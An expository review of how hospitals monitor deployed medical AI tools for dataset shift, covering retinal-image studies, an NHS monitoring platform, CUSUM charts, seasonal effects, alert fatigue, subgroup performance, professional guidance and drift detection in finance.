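Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, and the monitor could barely do so. It needed 30,000 training images to detect the shift to women 79% of the time. Patient records would reveal the shift far sooner. Women made up 60% of the original patients, so without a shift, the chance of seeing 14 women in a row would be less than one in a thousand.

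Hospitals can detect shift with much less data by monitoring recorded attributes directly. Koch and colleagues reply that the relevant attributes are often unrecorded or unknown, so they test the images instead.

Rabanser and colleagues found a different ranking of methods, in which a classifier of this kind did worst in small samples and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on softmax outputs did best. Koch and colleagues could train on many more images, and they suggest that engineers simply know how to train ordinary classifiers well. With only 100 images, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests still detected the shift to patients with other eye diseases. These tests need no training data from the new hospital, so they are more practical in the first weeks of use.

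In the Ontario data, shifts towards a single ethnic group followed the same pattern as shifts in age. A shift to Latin American patients, who already made up about 70% of the total, was the hardest to detect.

### A monitoring platform in two NHS trusts

Both of those studies built monitors for research. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) installed a commercial platform at two NHS trusts in the UK and used it to monitor two chest X-ray products. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform. The study used old X-rays, 898 from one trust and 564 from the other, and the results did not affect patient care.

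The platform processed images inside each hospital and shared only summary results. Each image's results appeared on the dashboard after 20 seconds on average. This supports the claim that such monitoring is technically feasible, but the evidence that it can detect a shift is weaker.

The input monitor measured how far each image's embedding was from the average embedding and flagged 78 of the 898 images. But the researchers had set the threshold near the 90th percentile of those same images' distances. A threshold set this way would flag just under 10% of almost any batch, so the number of flags is not evidence of a shift. The flags were still useful for quality control, since most were for images with real problems, such as a badly positioned patient.

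A second monitor used CUSUM charts to track how often each product reported each finding, after adjusting for age and sex. Suppose a product normally reports a finding in 10% of similar patients. Doubling the odds would raise this to 18%, so each positive result adds 0.60 to the running sum and each negative one subtracts 0.10. The monitor used a separate chart to detect a halving of the odds.

Each chart had a 5% probability of a false alarm. Four charts raised alarms, including one for an apparent increase in chest masses. If the two products had 40 findings between them, there would be 80 charts, and about four would raise a false alarm even without a shift. Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts and acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance.

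The third monitor tracked how often radiologists and radiographers accepted the products' results. Acceptance was stable at one trust. At the other, it rose in the fitted model from about 71% to 83% over ten sessions, although no individual reader's chart crossed its limits. Without correct labels, the researchers could not tell whether readers had learned when to rely on the products or had stopped checking their results. Many hospitals would like to use agreement with staff as a substitute for labels, but agreement can rise while accuracy falls if staff increasingly accept whatever the product reports.

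### Seasons, software updates and lost data

Seasonal illness can look like a lasting shift. Suppose lung infections rise from 10% to 20% of patients every winter. A monitor that uses a summer reference sample would probably raise the same alarm every year. Comparing January with the previous January avoids this, but the previous January may have had an unusually mild flu season. Five years of records contain only five winters to compare, however many images were taken in each.

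Kore and colleagues mention seasonal effects but do not measure them. Their monitor compared periods about two months apart, so it also compared winter with spring. Finlayson and colleagues suggest training models on all seasons or using different models at different times of year.

Finlayson and colleagues also list technical causes. A routine update to a patient-record system can change the definition of a variable that a model uses. A more sensitive blood test changes what a detectable result means. A hospital that adopts a new set of diagnostic codes may no longer record diagnoses in the form the model requires.

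Simple checks can detect many of these faults quickly. Suppose a field is normally missing from 2% of records, and an update removes it from all of them. The first three records after the update are strong evidence of a fault, because three independent records would all lack the field by chance only once in 125,000 times. A subtle change in a field's definition is harder to detect, but IT staff who know about the update can warn the model's owners before any data arrive.

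Input monitors miss some failures. If a broken connection stops a scanner from sending images, the images that still arrive may look normal. For this reason, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) recommends tracking the cases that a tool fails to process.

The monitor can fail too. The platform that Luis and colleagues tested kept raw monitoring data for 30 days, and the team extracted the data from one trust too late, losing the results of two of the three monitors there. The Ontario hospitals would take about a month to collect 4,000 images, so a monitor with the same 30-day limit could delete the start of a window before it was full.

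### Too many alarms and nobody to answer them

A hospital that monitors many models can generate more alarms than its staff can investigate. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors its own radiology algorithms, 17 of which it had put into practice by then. If each of 17 algorithms had 30 charts, and each chart had a 1% chance of a false alarm each week, staff would face about five false alarms a week.

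Little has been published on how staff respond to alarms about dataset shift, but sepsis alerts give some idea of how they respond to too many alarms. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The article attributes this to alert fatigue, workload and the model's errors. Sepsis alerts concern individual patients who need care now, so a vague warning about a data distribution may get even less attention.

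An alarm about shift is also harder to assign to one person. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) explain that finding the cause takes close cooperation between the model's developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians. Each may assume that someone else is dealing with the alarm.

Stanford Health Care plans in advance how to respond to changes in its deployed AI systems. In *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025) describe plans that state what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what that person should do. The plans cover software faults and benefit to patients as well as accuracy. They warn that this work is expensive for smaller health systems, and that departments may disagree about what counts as success.

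At Michigan, nurses had someone to complain to, and a committee had the power to switch the model off. These arrangements worked without a statistical monitor, but only after weeks of rising alerts.

### Small groups and average performance

Koch and colleagues found that their model detected, on average, 66% of eye disease cases that needed referral, but the rate ranged from 50% to 79% depending on the patient's ethnicity. A clinic whose patients came mainly from the group with the lowest detection rate could therefore miss far more cases than expected from the average.

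The 50% figure, for Native American patients, is uncertain because it comes from only 261 test images. If the disease was as common in these images as in the whole test set, only about 37 showed disease that needed referral, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The group's small size makes the problem easy to overlook and hard to measure.

Monitoring the overall error rate does little to protect these groups. Suppose a group makes up 2% of patients and its error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, while everyone else's stays at 10%. The overall rate rises to only 10.2%. Detecting that increase would take about 430,000 labelled cases at the usual target, while checking the group separately would take about 210 from that group. A small hospital might still need years to collect them, and a monitor that checks many groups needs a stricter threshold for each.

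Kore and colleagues saw a milder version of this. When they changed the share of patients from each hospital site, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings moved more. But the individual scores were very noisy, so watching all of them would again produce too many alarms.

Audits can also hide a change. Kore and colleagues imagine a hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once its patient mix. If the error rate is 8% for men and 20% for women, the audit gives an overall rate of about 9%. If the mix then reverses, the true rate becomes about 19%, but the audit still gives 9%. By monitoring the patient mix, the hospital would know to change its sample, so monitoring can be useful even where labels are plentiful.

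### Professional advice and current practice

Brady and colleagues, writing for five radiology societies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, recommend re-evaluating every AI tool at least once a year and whenever the manufacturer releases a new version. They also advise hospitals to record what the input data look like when they accept a tool, watch for changes from that baseline, and plan what to do if performance falls.

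An annual check is a modest standard, because if accuracy drops suddenly at a random time, the hospital will measure it six months later on average. Brady and colleagues consider continuous monitoring better, but too expensive for most institutions to develop themselves. They also cite a survey in which a large majority of respondents did not regularly check their tools' diagnostic accuracy.

Feng and colleagues recommend control charts, which plot a statistic over time with limits for its normal range. Charts of accuracy work best when the correct answer arrives soon after the prediction. In breast screening it does not arrive soon, so *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* rejects these charts and instead compares the distribution of the tool's results with a known distribution.

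*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* argues for formal tests with known error rates. It proposes first testing whether the data have changed and then whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a set tolerance. This order would keep harmless shifts from triggering drastic action, but a hospital still needs labels for the second test.

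The paper criticises conformal test martingales because they assume exchangeable data, while hospital records are correlated. The criticism is fair, but the two-sample tests the paper recommends assume independent data, a stronger condition. On the sepsis data above, such a test would have raised false alarms unless someone had first measured the normal week-to-week variation.

The same paper cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for monitoring after deployment. The review examined gaps in reporting, so some manufacturers may have plans they did not publish. AMIA's *Scaling AI Monitoring in Clinical Care*, a conference session of medical informatics specialists, also notes that few health systems have robust processes for continuous monitoring. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical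 AI* suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide it.

Koch and colleagues explain that manufacturers in the European Union must monitor their medical devices' performance after sale. If a monitor detected a shift, the manufacturer would investigate the cause, reconsider the risks and document the result, but it would have to take further action only if the shift made that necessary. In the US, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* points out that the public database of device problems has no way to report a change in input data, because such a change is not an "adverse event". One hospital's early warning may therefore never reach other users of the same model.

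Monitoring becomes more important when no person checks the results. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that hospitals can no longer compare a tool's reports with radiologists' if radiologists stop reading those images. It suggests sending a random selection of the "normal" X-rays to radiologists. The sample would have to be large if misses were rare. If the miss rate were 1 in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 images would have a 37% chance of containing no misses.

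### Reports from other industries

Detailed records from outside medicine are harder to find. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) mentions systems that look for faults in water pipes and systems that tutor students. Operators learn how these systems behave mainly from operating data. The paper discusses when such data can support claims about performance, since companies usually collect them for other purposes.

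Large finance companies have so much data that computing time can also limit the choice of test, according to researchers at American Express in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025). The researchers divide the data into batches, measure the distance between old and new data in each batch, and apply a t-test to the results, instead of running an MMD permutation test on all the data at once. For 5,000 inputs, using 50 batches takes about 50,000 times less computation than a permutation test with 1,000 shuffles.

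Tan and colleagues found that their method had more power than the alternatives when computing time was limited. However, they tested it only on simulated data with abrupt shifts, and they report no alarms from the company's own models. Solozobov ran monitors on real loan records, but only retrospectively. Neither source reports how often a bank's staff receive such alarms or what they do about them.
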